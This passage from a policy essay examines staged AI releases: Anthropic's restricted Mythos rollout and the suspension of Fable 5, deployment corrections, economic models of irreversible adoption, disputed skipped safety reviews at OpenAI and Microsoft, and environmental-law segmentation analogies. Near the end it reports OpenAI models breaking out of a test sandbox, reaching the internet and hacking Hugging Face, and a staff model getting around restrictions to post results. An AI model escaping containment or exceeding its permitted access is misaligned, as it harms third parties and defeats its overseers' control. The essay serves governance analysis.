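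The restricted stage gave defenders time to find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. It also showed how slowly software maintainers fixed them. According to WaveSpeed, an AI vendor, Anthropic's 22 May update showed that maintainers had patched only 97 of the 1,596 flaws disclosed to them, or about 6%. Tests of the model alone would not have revealed this, because the obstacle was the maintainers' capacity to make repairs. WaveSpeed described this backlog of unpatched flaws as Anthropic's reason for not yet releasing the model publicly.

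In a passage that WaveSpeed quotes, Anthropic also said it would introduce new safeguards with a forthcoming Claude Opus model and refine them there, because that model posed less risk. This was a sensible plan, since it let Anthropic test a safeguard without releasing the most dangerous model the safeguard is supposed to control. A failure on the weaker model would do less damage.

When Anthropic introduced Claude Opus 4.8 in late May, it said it was still developing the stronger cyber safeguards that Mythos-class models would need for general release. On 2 June, 9to5Mac (2026) reported that Anthropic was expanding Glasswing to around 200 organisations, each of which had to meet security requirements. A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public model with safeguards against hacking and sensitive biological questions. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general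 use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient for such a model. Existing partners got Claude Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted.

Even if Glasswing had gone perfectly, it would have been weak evidence about Fable 5. Its members were vetted organisations with a reason to protect software, whereas the public release depended on whether safety classifiers, which detect and block dangerous requests, could withstand strangers trying to defeat them. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Fable 5 had these classifiers and Mythos 5 did not, so partners using Mythos 5 couldn't test them. The developer also couldn't assume that defenders had caught up on patching. Only 18 days had passed since the 22 May update, and unless repairs had sped up enormously, most of the disclosed flaws were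 still open.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that on 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to be sure of complying with the export control directive. The company said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, but it understood that the government believed a way to bypass safeguards had been found.

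There is little evidence of a serious flaw, so this is a weak example of a public release exposing something the restricted stage had missed. TestingCatalog (2026) reported that the weaknesses were limited and also present in other language models. Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford and a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of research on Fable by Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider. He found no risks that other public models didn't already pose, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*. He told reporters that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry thought the government's action had a factual basis.

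Stamos also works for an AI security company, and his argument is about marginal risk. It shows that withdrawing Fable 5 may have achieved little while similar models stayed available, but not that Fable 5 was safe. The government may have had evidence it didn't share, so outsiders can't tell whether the stop was justified or a false alarm. If it was a false alarm, it caused considerable disruption. TechCentral reported that on 26 June Anthropic said the government had allowed it to restore Mythos 5 to some trusted US organisations, but Fable 5 was still offline. Xataka (2026), a Spanish technology site, put the suspension at almost three weeks.

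Xataka also points out that restricted releases in general prevent outsiders from auditing a model, because they can't use it. A small stage reduces the number of potential attackers, but also the number of independent researchers who might find a flaw and publish it. Developers can partly make up for this by giving access to independent testers as well as customers, since customers have less reason to look for embarrassing results.

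### Turning a model off

Both episodes show that a developer can very quickly withdraw a hosted model, one that runs on its own servers. OpenAI took about a day to restore the old GPT-4o, partly to avoid causing new problems. Anthropic disabled its two models on the day it received the directive.

O'Brien and colleagues describe withdrawal as the most drastic of five "deployment corrections". A developer can also block particular users, limit how often people can use a model, restrict its features or outputs, or forbid certain uses. These measures address different dangers. Blocking known offenders won't help if the model gives ordinary customers harmful advice, but filtering its answers might. Limiting requests can slow the production of misinformation but does less to prevent a harm that takes only one answer.

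They recommend that developers prepare these measures in advance, including deciding who can order them and what would trigger them. The Fable suspension shows why. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) stresses that the government's order applied to foreign nationals. It did not require a general shutdown, but Anthropic turned the models off for Americans too. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised other companies to consider whether they need controls for checking users' nationality. A developer that hasn't built a narrow restriction may have to choose between shutting a model down for everyone and doing nothing.

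A small stage helps less when the developer can quickly withdraw the model. Suppose harm builds up steadily with use, and the developer can withdraw the model after only a tenth of the harm from a wide release has occurred. L then falls from 100 to 10. Releasing the flawed model to everyone leads to a loss of 10, and a small stage with s = 0.25 only reduces that to 9.5. A perfect response to the small stage would still halve the loss to 5. If the harm can't be reversed, L stays at 100 and the small stage matters much more, so developers have the strongest reason to stage releases they can't take back.

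Published weights are the clearest example of a release that can't be undone. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open models from their framework because its restrictions would be "largely unenforceable". Staging can still help before the weights are published, for instance if the developer first hosts the model for some months and studies how people use it. After publication, later gates control only future versions, as with GPT-2.

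A customer of a hosted model can save its answers and use them to train a competing model. Xataka reported that OpenAI had broken up a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning and had attributed the campaign partly to people linked to the AI developer Moonshot AI. Withdrawing a model stops further extraction, but it doesn't erase what others have already collected, an attack tool that someone wrote with the model's help, or the details of an unpatched flaw.

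Restrictions are harder to impose when customers depend on a model, so O'Brien and colleagues suggest that contracts should allow for restrictions from the start and that customers should have fallback systems. In their hypothetical case, the company restores the old limit on requests but exempts approved customers such as emergency services, because cutting them off could itself be dangerous.

Individuals can depend on a model too. After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI acknowledged that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. It could reverse that update fairly easily because users had had it for only a few days and were going back to a version they knew. Withdrawing a model that people had confided in for a year would probably be harder, even if the technical steps were the same. A developer that lengthens a stage to notice delayed harm also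 gives users more time to become attached to the model.

### Economic models of irreversible harm

Economists have studied this trade-off with models in which society can learn about a new technology while adopting it. These models concern adoption across a whole economy, not one company's release, but they show which assumptions favour going slowly.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Acemoglu and Lensman consider a technology that speeds up economic growth but may lead to a disaster. If the disaster happens, some sectors that have adopted the technology can't switch back. One of their examples is secondary education, where schools might be unable to give up language models even after learning that the models harm students. Every year without a disaster makes society somewhat more confident that none will come. They conclude that adoption should be gradual, typically starting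 slowly and speeding up once the risk looks small.

In their numerical example, confidence that the technology is safe grows slowly. They assume a 20% chance that it is disastrous and, if it is, that the disaster takes 20 years on average to arrive. Ten years without a disaster then lower the 20% only to about 13%. They also assume that half the adopting sectors couldn't switch back, and that damages would be one to five times a sector's output. Under these assumptions, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8%.

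A better technology should spread more slowly because they assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Faster growth also makes future benefits so large that a short delay matters less by comparison. If damages are small relative to the technology's output, faster growth speeds up adoption instead. They caution that nobody knows the right values for these numbers, so the 40 and 60 years shouldn't be treated as a timetable for AI.

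In this model, private companies adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. One remedy, which Acemoglu and Lensman call a regulatory sandbox, lets low-risk sectors adopt it freely while high-risk sectors wait until it looks safer. OpenAI's two-track release of GPT-6 Astra followed a similar logic.

Acemoglu and Lensman's argument relies heavily on the assumption that society learns about a technology's danger as time passes, however few people use it. Gans disputes this assumption. He calls this kind of learning "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning by doing, where people discover harms by using the technology, and wider use makes discovery more likely. If society learns only by doing, it learns nothing about the danger by waiting to use the technology.

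In Gans's two-period model, the right policy also depends on whether society can undo adoption. In an invented example, full adoption brings a benefit of 1 in each period, but harmful AI also causes damage of 4 in each period, and society values the second period at 90% of the first. Without a chance to learn whether AI is harmful, society should adopt it only if the probability of harm is below 25%. At 26%, if adoption is reversible, the best policy is to adopt AI everywhere at once, find out whether it is harmful and abandon it if so. If adoption is irreversible, the best policy is to adopt it in a little under half the economy and expand only if no harm appears. At 35%, full adoption is still worthwhile if it can be reversed, but if it can't, society shouldn't start at all.

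Supporters of release can use Gans's result to argue for going beyond a small pilot when they can reverse a mistake, and critics can use it to argue against even a pilot when they can't and the danger is large enough. In Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, he favours small-scale experiments that reveal harms while people can still limit the damage. But in his model, full adoption reveals any harm with certainty by the second period. The A/B test of GPT-4o found nothing because OpenAI measured the wrong thing, and wider adoption doesn't guarantee that a developer will avoid that mistake.

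The two kinds of learning also suit different dangers. Developers can learn a good deal from controlled tests about how well a model can help design a pathogen, without giving the public access to it. They are much less likely to learn from such tests how millions of people will respond to a flattering chatbot. A plan that stages access the same way for both will probably be too loose for the pathogen or too strict for the chatbot.

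Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model both kinds of learning at once in *Technology Speed Limits*. In their model, technology can expand but never shrink, and the company knows at least as much as the regulator. The company also benefits more than society if things go well, or suffers less if they go badly. They show that the regulator can protect itself against the worst case with an "adaptive speed limit", a cap on how far the technology can expand in each period. The regulator adjusts the cap as evidence comes in, and the company can always go more slowly.

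This works even if the regulator doesn't know what the company privately knows. A company that stays below the cap may have learned something worrying or may want to wait for more information. In the model, that choice never leaves society worse off than if the regulator had set the pace itself. An earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), reaches a related conclusion, combining a fixed tax on risky research with a hard quota on experimentation.

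Koh and Sanguanmoo also find that, when the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy with this worst-case guarantee that the regulator would still want to follow at every later point. This matters for staged release because a developer can promise in January to stop in June and then find reasons not to. But the result assumes that the regulator's goals stay the same, so it wouldn't apply to a safety committee that starts giving more weight to revenue once thousands of customers depend on the model.

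For one company's release, such a cap might allow 2,000 customers until the end of March and allow more only if the evidence supports it. That would at least cover cases where a company gives more people access to an unchanged model, which most of the developers' triggers don't cover. The regulator would still have to decide how large each increase should be. The mathematics also depends on the regulator being able to judge how harmful the technology might be at each level, which people usually disagree about when an AI model is new.

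## Cases in which small steps are said to have gone unreviewed

A cap on how many people can use a model only works if the reviewers know when a company is about to exceed it, and the same is true of gates. In several disputed cases, most of them at OpenAI, critics say that a reviewing body never saw a step, or that directors were told the body had approved something when it hadn't.

Showing that an AI company dodged review on purpose requires evidence that someone knew a review was due and avoided it, for instance by hiding the step or misreporting what the reviewers had said. There can be more innocent explanations, although people often treat these cases as proof of intent. Two people can sincerely read a vague rule differently, and in a fast-growing company a review may be missed because everyone assumes that someone else has asked for it. From outside, an innocent lapse looks much the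 same as deliberate avoidance.

Many of the accusers also have a stake in the matter. Some are the directors who fired Sam Altman as OpenAI's chief executive in November 2023; he returned within days. Other evidence comes from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who owns a competing AI company.

### Bing in India, late 2022

In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz described the test in the New Yorker in April 2026. According to a summary of their article in the Indian outlet Madhyamam, *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, the users did not know they were using GPT-4. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test, and Microsoft went ahead without clearance from the two companies' joint Deployment Safety Board.

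Microsoft spokesperson Frank Shaw initially told The New York Times that the Indian tests had not involved GPT-4, but the company later confirmed that they had. As Madhyamam describes it, the confirmation did not address whether the joint board had cleared the model.

OpenAI's directors learned about the test in India by accident. In *OpenAI #16*, thezvi quotes the New Yorker's account, in which an employee pulled one director, Tasha McCauley, aside after a board meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, recalled that the incident was "kind of completely ignored". According to the same passage, Microsoft had not *completed* a required review, so a review may have been under way when the test began.

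Microsoft later described the joint board's remit as including "downstream deployment", which would be hard to reconcile with a claim that a small experiment in a search engine isn't a release. There is no sign that Microsoft made that claim. If OpenAI did advise against the India test, someone at Microsoft probably knew of the objection and went ahead anyway, which makes the test the strongest candidate for deliberate evasion among these cases. But advice from OpenAI is not a refusal by the joint board, and nobody has published what the advice was or who received it.

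Madhyamam reports that OpenAI's leadership did not learn of the test at the time. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI having advised against the test, unless the advice came from staff below the leadership. Altman may have hidden the test from the directors, or he may not have mentioned it because he knew little about it or considered it Microsoft's problem.

The test also produced a warning that Microsoft seems not to have used. On 23 November 2022, a user named Deepa Gupta wrote a post on Microsoft's support forum titled "this AI chatbot 'Sidney' is misbehaving". Sidney, more often spelled Sydney, was the code name for Bing Chat, and Gupta complained that it was rude. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* found that the thread described what many others saw after the public preview opened in February 2023, when the chatbot became erratic in long conversations.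 Microsoft then limited conversations to five turns, which it could probably have done in November.

This case is awkward for supporters of staged release because the small stage did what they say it should. Real use exposed a flaw more than two months before the wider launch, and the evidence was on Microsoft's own website. Windows Central concluded that Microsoft had been either ignorant of its chatbot's behaviour or negligent. Ignorance seems more likely. One forum post is easy to miss, and an employee who read the thread might have blamed Gupta, who had sworn at the chatbot and threatened to expose it. In the cost model from the previous section, the chance that the developer would act on the exposed flaw was close to zero.

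The complaint doesn't prove that GPT-4 was at fault, since Windows Central does not identify the model that Gupta was talking to. It is also uncertain whether the joint board would have helped. A review before the test would have come too early to consider the complaint, though one before the February launch could have done so. Microsoft has said that the joint board did review GPT-4, but it is unclear whether anyone showed the board what Indian users had written.

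thezvi thinks the test had permanent effects, because it put the idea of Sydney into the text on which developers train later models. It is hard to blame India for much of that, given how many more people wrote about Sydney after February. But he is right that a developer can't undo this kind of effect by withdrawing the model.

### The features that Helen Toner checked

In the winter of 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director who worked on AI policy, checked the paperwork and found that the joint board had approved only one. This account comes from a book by Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal, based on interviews with insiders and summarised in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. In *OpenAI #12*, thezvi considers Hagey's reporting by far the most thorough on Altman's firing.

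If Hagey's account is right, Altman told the directors something false, but that doesn't mean OpenAI released anything without review. GPT-4 did not become public until March 2023, so the joint board still had time to consider the other two enhancements. Altman may have lied, or he may have heard that approval was coming and spoken as if it had already been given, which is careless but common. To tell which, an investigator would need to know what Altman had seen before the meeting.

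Even an honest mistake of this kind matters, because a false assurance can keep directors from stepping in. Toner caught the error because she, apparently unlike her colleagues, asked for documents instead of relying on the chief executive's summary.

Telling safety staff about a plan is also different from getting their approval. thezvi quotes a later example from the New Yorker, about Altman's plan for a chip company that might raise trillions of dollars. Altman insisted at an internal meeting that safety teams had been "looped in". Jan Leike, who helped lead one of those teams, wrote to urge him not to falsely suggest that they had approved the effort. The plan was not a model release, but the same confusion could easily arise over one.

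In 2024 Toner said that Altman always had an "innocuous-sounding explanation" for the board's concerns. She said that after years of this, the four directors who fired him could no longer believe him. OpenAI did not respond when Fortune (2024) asked for comment. Toner was not a neutral witness by then. She also accused Altman of lying to other directors to get her off the board after she co-wrote a paper that favoured Anthropic's approach to safety over OpenAI's. Fortune (2026) reported that she and McCauley later appeared as witnesses in Musk's case.

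### GPT-4 Turbo, autumn 2023

OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023 as a cheaper version of GPT-4 that could handle much longer documents. The dispute is about whether it needed the joint board's review and what Altman told colleagues about that.

The best evidence is Mira Murati's video deposition, which jurors saw in May 2026. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Altman had told Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, that the company's legal team had cleared a new model to bypass the joint board. When a lawyer asked whether she believed Altman was telling the truth, Murati answered "no". She also said that he would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*.

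Harrison Dupré does not name the model, but other evidence in the case points to GPT-4 Turbo. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, had written a long memo for the independent directors before they fired Altman. One part accused Altman of lying to Murati about whether Jason Kwon, a senior executive, thought the joint board had to be involved. In his own deposition in October 2025, Sutskever said that this material had come from Murati and that he had never spoken to Kwon about it. He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the joint board. He also conceded that when he wrote the memo, he thought he knew whether Altman supported or opposed a review, but hadn't really known.

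Murati's testimony is stronger evidence than the memo because she heard Altman's statement herself and described it under oath. But she testified about what Altman told her and whether she believed it, which doesn't directly show what the lawyers had told him or establish that OpenAI released the model without a review.

Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer, an expert witness, said that a nonprofit's board cannot accept such conduct. According to Piedmont Exedra, he was assuming that Molo would prove the facts, so his opinion is not evidence that a review was skipped.

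The jury rejected Musk's suit later in May (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Musk had sued over OpenAI's shift from its original nonprofit form, so the verdict does not settle whether the joint board should have reviewed GPT-4 Turbo.

People could reasonably disagree about whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a review. Microsoft's October 2023 description tied the joint board's reviews to capability thresholds, and a cheaper GPT-4 arguably crossed none of them. Others could reply that much longer inputs and lower prices would change what people did with the model. If Altman had told the joint board that the model crossed no threshold and it had agreed, there would have been little to object to. On Murati's account, though, he cited a legal clearance that she did not believe existed. If she is right, his statement was false whether or not the model needed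 a review.

OpenAI's main answer to the accusations of 2023 was an inquiry by the law firm WilmerHale. In March 2024 OpenAI announced that the inquiry had found that the directors fired Altman because trust had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or security. This does not necessarily contradict Toner's account, because a director can stop trusting what the chief executive says about safety reviews without believing that any particular product is dangerous.

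The law firm never released a report, so outsiders can't check what it found about the joint board. thezvi, relying on the New Yorker, calls the inquiry "mostly fake" because it focused on possible crimes and ignored most of the conduct that had worried the directors. Altman said he believed every director who joined after his return had heard an oral briefing, but a person with direct knowledge told the New Yorker that this was a lie.

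Sutskever's memo and a similar set of notes by Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic, mostly record small incidents. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) quotes the New Yorker article's description of them as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Farrow and Marantz wrote in that article that neither set contains a smoking gun. No single incident seemed serious enough to act on, so the directors were in much the same position as reviewers who see only one step of a release at a time.

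Adding up the incidents is reasonable, but they may share an error, just as release stages may share a hidden flaw. Several entries in Sutskever's memo depended on what Murati had told him, and he didn't check them with the other people involved. If she had misunderstood one conversation, he might have counted the same error more than once. Amodei's notes are more useful in this respect because he reached a similar view separately and had left the company years earlier.

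### Labels that decide whether a report is due

According to Khaleej Times, former director Shivon Zilis testified that the board was concerned that OpenAI had released ChatGPT without telling them. OpenAI had introduced it in November 2022 as a "research preview", and customers could already use similar models through the API. Managers might therefore sincerely have considered it too minor to mention, but within months it became one of the most widely used products in the world.

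In two cases from 2025, companies used such labels to explain why they had not published a safety report. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to developers on 14 April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that there would be no separate card because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model".

OpenAI had good reason to say that GPT-4.1 wasn't its strongest model, since it released the more capable o3 two days later. But GPT-4.1 was a large improvement on GPT-4o, which many developers were using. OpenAI reported scores of 54.6% for GPT-4.1 and 33.2% for GPT-4o on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. Whether the step looks small depends on whether GPT-4.1 is compared with o3 or GPT-4o. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, argued that the improvement made a safety report more important. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher who later criticised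 the GPT-4o update, noted that system cards were the industry's main way of describing its safety tests but that publishing them was voluntary.

A month later OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems work, defended the decision, saying the model added no new ways to interact with it and did not surpass o3 in intelligence. This is a decent argument about dangerous capabilities, because if o3 can't help a novice make a weapon, a weaker model probably can't either. It is a poorer argument about behaviour, because a less capable model may still refuse fewer harmful requests or give worse advice to someone in distress.

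Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 as an "experimental" model, then opened it to free users of its Gemini app within days. It published the model card on 16 April. Tulsee Doshi, a product director for Gemini, told TechCrunch Google had not published a card sooner because the release was experimental. She said such releases let Google put a model out in a limited way and collect feedback before a full launch. She also said Google had already tested the model for safety, including with adversarial tests.

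Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy & Technology called the card meagre when it appeared and saw signs of a race to the bottom on safety and transparency. In an August 2025 letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI, about 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking a promise it had made at an AI summit in Seoul to be open about its safety testing. Google said it was keeping its commitments.

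The two sides used different launch dates. Google counted from general availability, which came in June, so by its definition the model card was about two months early. If the launch date is when ordinary people could first use Gemini 2.5 Pro, the card was about three weeks late. Google's "experimental" label described how finished it thought the product was but didn't limit how many people could use it. The claim that the release was limited became much weaker once anyone with the free app could try the model.

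Both cases lacked a public report, but neither is evidence that a company skipped its internal review. Both companies also gave their reasons openly when journalists asked, unlike in the conduct Murati described. These look like disagreements about scope in which the company's interpretation suited its own interests. Each developer picked the label that determined what it owed the public. This can have the same result as evasion even if everyone is sincere. Without a report, outsiders can't tell whether the tests went well, went badly or never took place.

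### Harm before any release

Both sides in all of these disputes assume that the danger begins when people outside the company get the model. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment, connected to the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. This happened during testing, so OpenAI could not have prevented it by refusing to release a model.

In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the attack. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and that it misled the public. His office claims this created a public nuisance and broke a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices. It called the attack "entirely foreseeable", arguing that OpenAI had chosen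 a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. The state served an investigative subpoena in September and says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions.

No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI had earlier called the attack a "warning shot" and evidence that capable AI agents can now work around technical controls and take dangerous actions that no human directed. It said it was building stronger controls on its agents and more isolated test environments, and spending more on ways to intervene quickly.

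OpenAI's statement presents the attack as a lesson for the whole world, while Bonta calls it the predictable result of a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. If nobody could have expected the attack, OpenAI's response is roughly what supporters of learning in stages would want. But if OpenAI already had good evidence that its models might do this, it should have acted on it before the test.

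OpenAI had some evidence of the general danger, because the long-running model it had given to staff had already got around restrictions, once to post results publicly. OpenAI must have seen the first of these failures before the attack on Hugging Face, because its 20 July account covers several weeks of use after the fixes. This makes it harder to claim that the general danger was a surprise, but it doesn't show that OpenAI could have foreseen an attack on another company, which was much more serious than an unauthorised post. A court would also want to know whether the people who ran the July test had heard about the earlier failures. If they hadn't, that would suggest a failure of process rather than a decision to ignore the danger.

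A veto over release can keep a model away from criminals who would use it to attack hospitals, and from millions of people who might rely on its bad advice. It can also stop a company from publishing weights, which cannot be recalled. But it does not prevent harm during training, testing or use by staff, over which a reviewing body would need separate authority. OpenAI's safety committee reportedly has this kind of veto, which applies to the release of new products.

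If a veto covers only outside release, a company that is refused can keep the model for its own staff. It then loses less from the refusal, because it can still use the model to write software or help build the next one. OpenAI's 2025 idea of withholding a dangerous model but releasing what it had produced is a version of this.

Internal-only use has advantages. Staff are few, and the company can identify them, monitor what they do, and switch the model off without disrupting service to customers. These are strong reasons to keep a model internal if its main danger is misuse by outsiders.

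The main counterargument is that a company that kept its best models to itself would gain an advantage over everyone else, and outsiders would have less chance to discover what the models could do. Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have written that the safer future is one in which power is "broadly distributed", so that more of the world can help build resilience to AI. They compare this with cars, which became safer through better roads and the enforcement of seat belt and traffic laws rather than by stopping people from driving.

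The argument suits OpenAI's business of selling access to its models, but that doesn't make it wrong. The comparison with cars works fairly well for harms that society can absorb and learn from, like the sycophantic GPT-4o update. It works less well for the attack on Hugging Face, which had no part in the test and no warning of it. Broad release wouldn't have removed that danger, since OpenAI would still have had to test its models first.

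## Tests that tell a staged plan from piecemeal evasion

Many of these disputes are about whether a small step was a separate project or part of a larger one that reviewers should have seen. Environmental lawyers have argued about the same question for decades. A company planning a long road may need an environmental assessment before building, and it might avoid one by applying for a few miles at a time. But builders also have honest reasons to work in phases, so courts have had to decide which divisions to allow.

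### The American tests and a pipeline in four parts

In the United States, the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) of 1970 requires federal agencies to assess the environmental effects of major projects that they carry out or permit. An agency "segments" its review when it treats related work as separate projects and so misses the combined effect. Regulators and judges developed several questions for spotting this:

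- Are the projects connected actions? Federal regulations counted projects as connected if one triggered another, if one couldn't proceed without another, or if they were interdependent parts of a larger project that justified them.
- Does each project have independent utility, meaning that it would be worth building even if the others never followed?
- Does each project have logical end points, such as the two cities that a highway joins?

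In *Delaware Riverkeeper Network, et al v FERC* (2014), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered these questions for a gas pipeline. Between 2010 and 2013, the Tennessee Gas Pipeline Company upgraded almost 200 miles of a line from Pennsylvania to New Jersey, laying a wider pipe beside the old one. It divided the work into four projects, which the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the agency that licenses such pipelines, reviewed one at a time. FERC found that the third project, 40 miles in five segments, would have no significant environmental impact. It left the other three projects out of that review, although the company was already building the first and applications for the other two were pending. Environmental groups sued. By their count, the third project cleared 265 acres of forest, and the four together permanently deforested 628.

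FERC replied that the third project was useful by itself because customers had signed contracts for the capacity it added. The judges weren't persuaded, since gas flowed through all the new segments and no customer took gas from the third project's part of the line. The company had also told FERC that the first project made the third much cheaper, and it wanted to combine their costs when it set prices. FERC then argued that no end point on the line was more logical than any other. The judges answered that this reasoning would have let FERC approve the pipeline in one-foot sections.

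Longer projects did not always add more capacity. The first project added about 130 miles of pipe and increased the line's daily capacity by 350,000 dekatherms (a dekatherm is roughly 1,000 cubic feet of gas). The third added only 40 miles of pipe but increased capacity by 636,000 dekatherms, because each new piece did more for a system that was already partly upgraded. Similarly, a small addition to an already capable AI model, such as connecting it to customers' email, could have a large effect.

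The company said it hadn't known, when it began the first project, that it would end up rebuilding the whole line. The judges accepted that this might be true but thought it didn't matter, because FERC could see how the projects fitted together by the time it reviewed the third. They did consider timing relevant, and wrote that if the first project had been in service for a decade, this would have supported reviewing the third alone. In a later case the same court called the overlap in time the "critical" factor, according to JD Supra's *Timing Is Almost Everything*.

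The judges accept some divisions. They cited an earlier case in which planners had dropped a large subway scheme in favour of a shorter line. The court let the agency assess that line by itself because the line had logical end points and independent utility, left alternatives open, and didn't irretrievably commit federal money to related projects.

The environmental groups won in June 2014, and the court sent the case back to FERC. By then the company had built all four projects. NEPA also requires an agency only to consider environmental damage, so FERC could have reviewed the whole line and approved it anyway.

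### California and Europe

California has its own rule against "piecemealing". Under the test from a 1988 case, *Laurel Heights*, an environmental report must cover a future expansion if the expansion is "a reasonably foreseeable consequence of the initial project" and would probably change the project's scope, nature or environmental effects (CEQA Developments, *Sixth District Rejects Piecemealing and Other CEQA Challenges to Ordinances*, 2017). In that case, as Hart notes on a land-law blog, the state's Supreme Court found that the University of California had wrongly split its review of a pharmacy school's relocation.

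The law firm Perkins Coie quotes a more recent ruling that allows separate reviews when projects have different proponents, serve different purposes or can go ahead independently. Agencies also don't have to assess what they can't foresee. When Santa Cruz County changed its rules on hotel height, density and parking, opponents wanted it to assess the hotels that developers might then build. The court found those hotels "wholly speculative", according to Justia's *Aptos Council v. County of Santa Cruz*.

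The European Union's Court of Justice has ruled repeatedly that a developer can't avoid an assessment by splitting a project. One case concerned works on Madrid's M-30 ring road. JASPERS (2016), an EU advisory body, records that the whole scheme far exceeded the threshold for an assessment and that some estimates put the resulting increase in traffic at nearly 25%.

According to *Environmental impact assessment of projects* (2022), a compilation of the Court's rulings, when a project needs several approvals, the authorities should assess it before the principal decision, which sets the limits for everything afterwards. If a significant effect only becomes apparent later, they must assess it then. An assessment after construction isn't equivalent to one beforehand.

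In 2015, for example, Belgium passed a law to keep two nuclear power stations producing electricity for ten more years. The nuclear regulator still had to approve later steps, but the Court held that the assessment should in principle have come before the law, because the law had already settled the essentials. In the invented company whose committee met only before the fourth step, the principal decision was probably to admit the first 20 firms.

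### What remains of the American rules

The American tests are much weaker than they were at the time of the pipeline case. On 29 May 2025 the US Supreme Court decided *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* by eight votes to none. *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County* (Kranz and Perls, 2025) explains that courts must now give agencies substantial deference. Agencies also needn't analyse the effects of projects that are separate in time or place, or outside their control.

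Federal agencies have also withdrawn written rules. In February 2025 the White House's Council on Environmental Quality withdrew its NEPA regulations, including the definition of connected actions on which the pipeline judges had relied. It confirmed the withdrawal in *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026). In February 2026 the Interior Department rescinded over 80% of its own NEPA regulations, including the requirement to analyse cumulative impacts, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *DOI Announces Major Rescission of NEPA Regulations*.

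Some of the rule against segmentation survives. JD Supra's *Supreme Court Decision in Seven County* notes that the justices left room for close cases, such as a housing development built next to a ski resort at the same time. But agencies defeated all four segmentation claims in *Recent NEPA Case Law (2025)*, Danko, Hernandez and Wagner's review of that year's federal appeals. Three of those rulings came after *Seven County*.

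One of the three closely resembles staged AI release. Gas Transmission Northwest, a pipeline company, had replaced some old compressors and artificially limited the new ones to the old capacity. FERC treated this as a replacement, which under its policy needed no further environmental review. The company later sought permission for an expansion that included removing the limits through a software change. Opponents wanted FERC to assess the replacement and the expansion together. The Fifth Circuit (2025), another federal appeals court, accepted that FERC hadn't denied the two phases were interdependent. It still upheld the separate reviews, because FERC had followed a longstanding policy and drawn a "manageable line" between the phases.

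An AI developer could do much the same by releasing a powerful model with its most dangerous abilities locked, getting a light review because the locked version does little that is new, and unlocking those abilities later. In the compressor case, a public agency decided where to divide the project, but an AI developer usually decides how to divide its own release, so a safety committee has less reason to defer. The older American tests are therefore a better guide for AI than the current ones, even though American courts no longer use them to decide most cases.

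### Where the comparison fails

Road planners know where a road will end and can map the whole route even if they have money for only a third of it, but an AI developer may not know what people will do with a model in a year, as OpenAI found with GPT-3. If reviewers ignored everything speculative, as the California court did with the hotels, a developer could exclude most of what matters from the review.

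A developer can still name in advance the groups that will get access, the abilities it will unlock and the safeguards it may relax, because these are its own decisions. The European rule on late effects can cover uses that nobody foresaw, since it requires reviewers to look again if one turns out to be dangerous.

Environmental rules also often depend on physical works. *Environmental impact assessment of projects* records that, under EU law, renewing an airport's operating permit doesn't count as a "project" unless someone alters the site. That would be a bad rule for AI, because a developer can widen access without altering the model. A Dutch case about cockle fishing fits AI better. Fishermen had dredged the same area for years under annual licences, but under the EU's habitat law the Court let each new licence count as a separate project that needed its own assessment.

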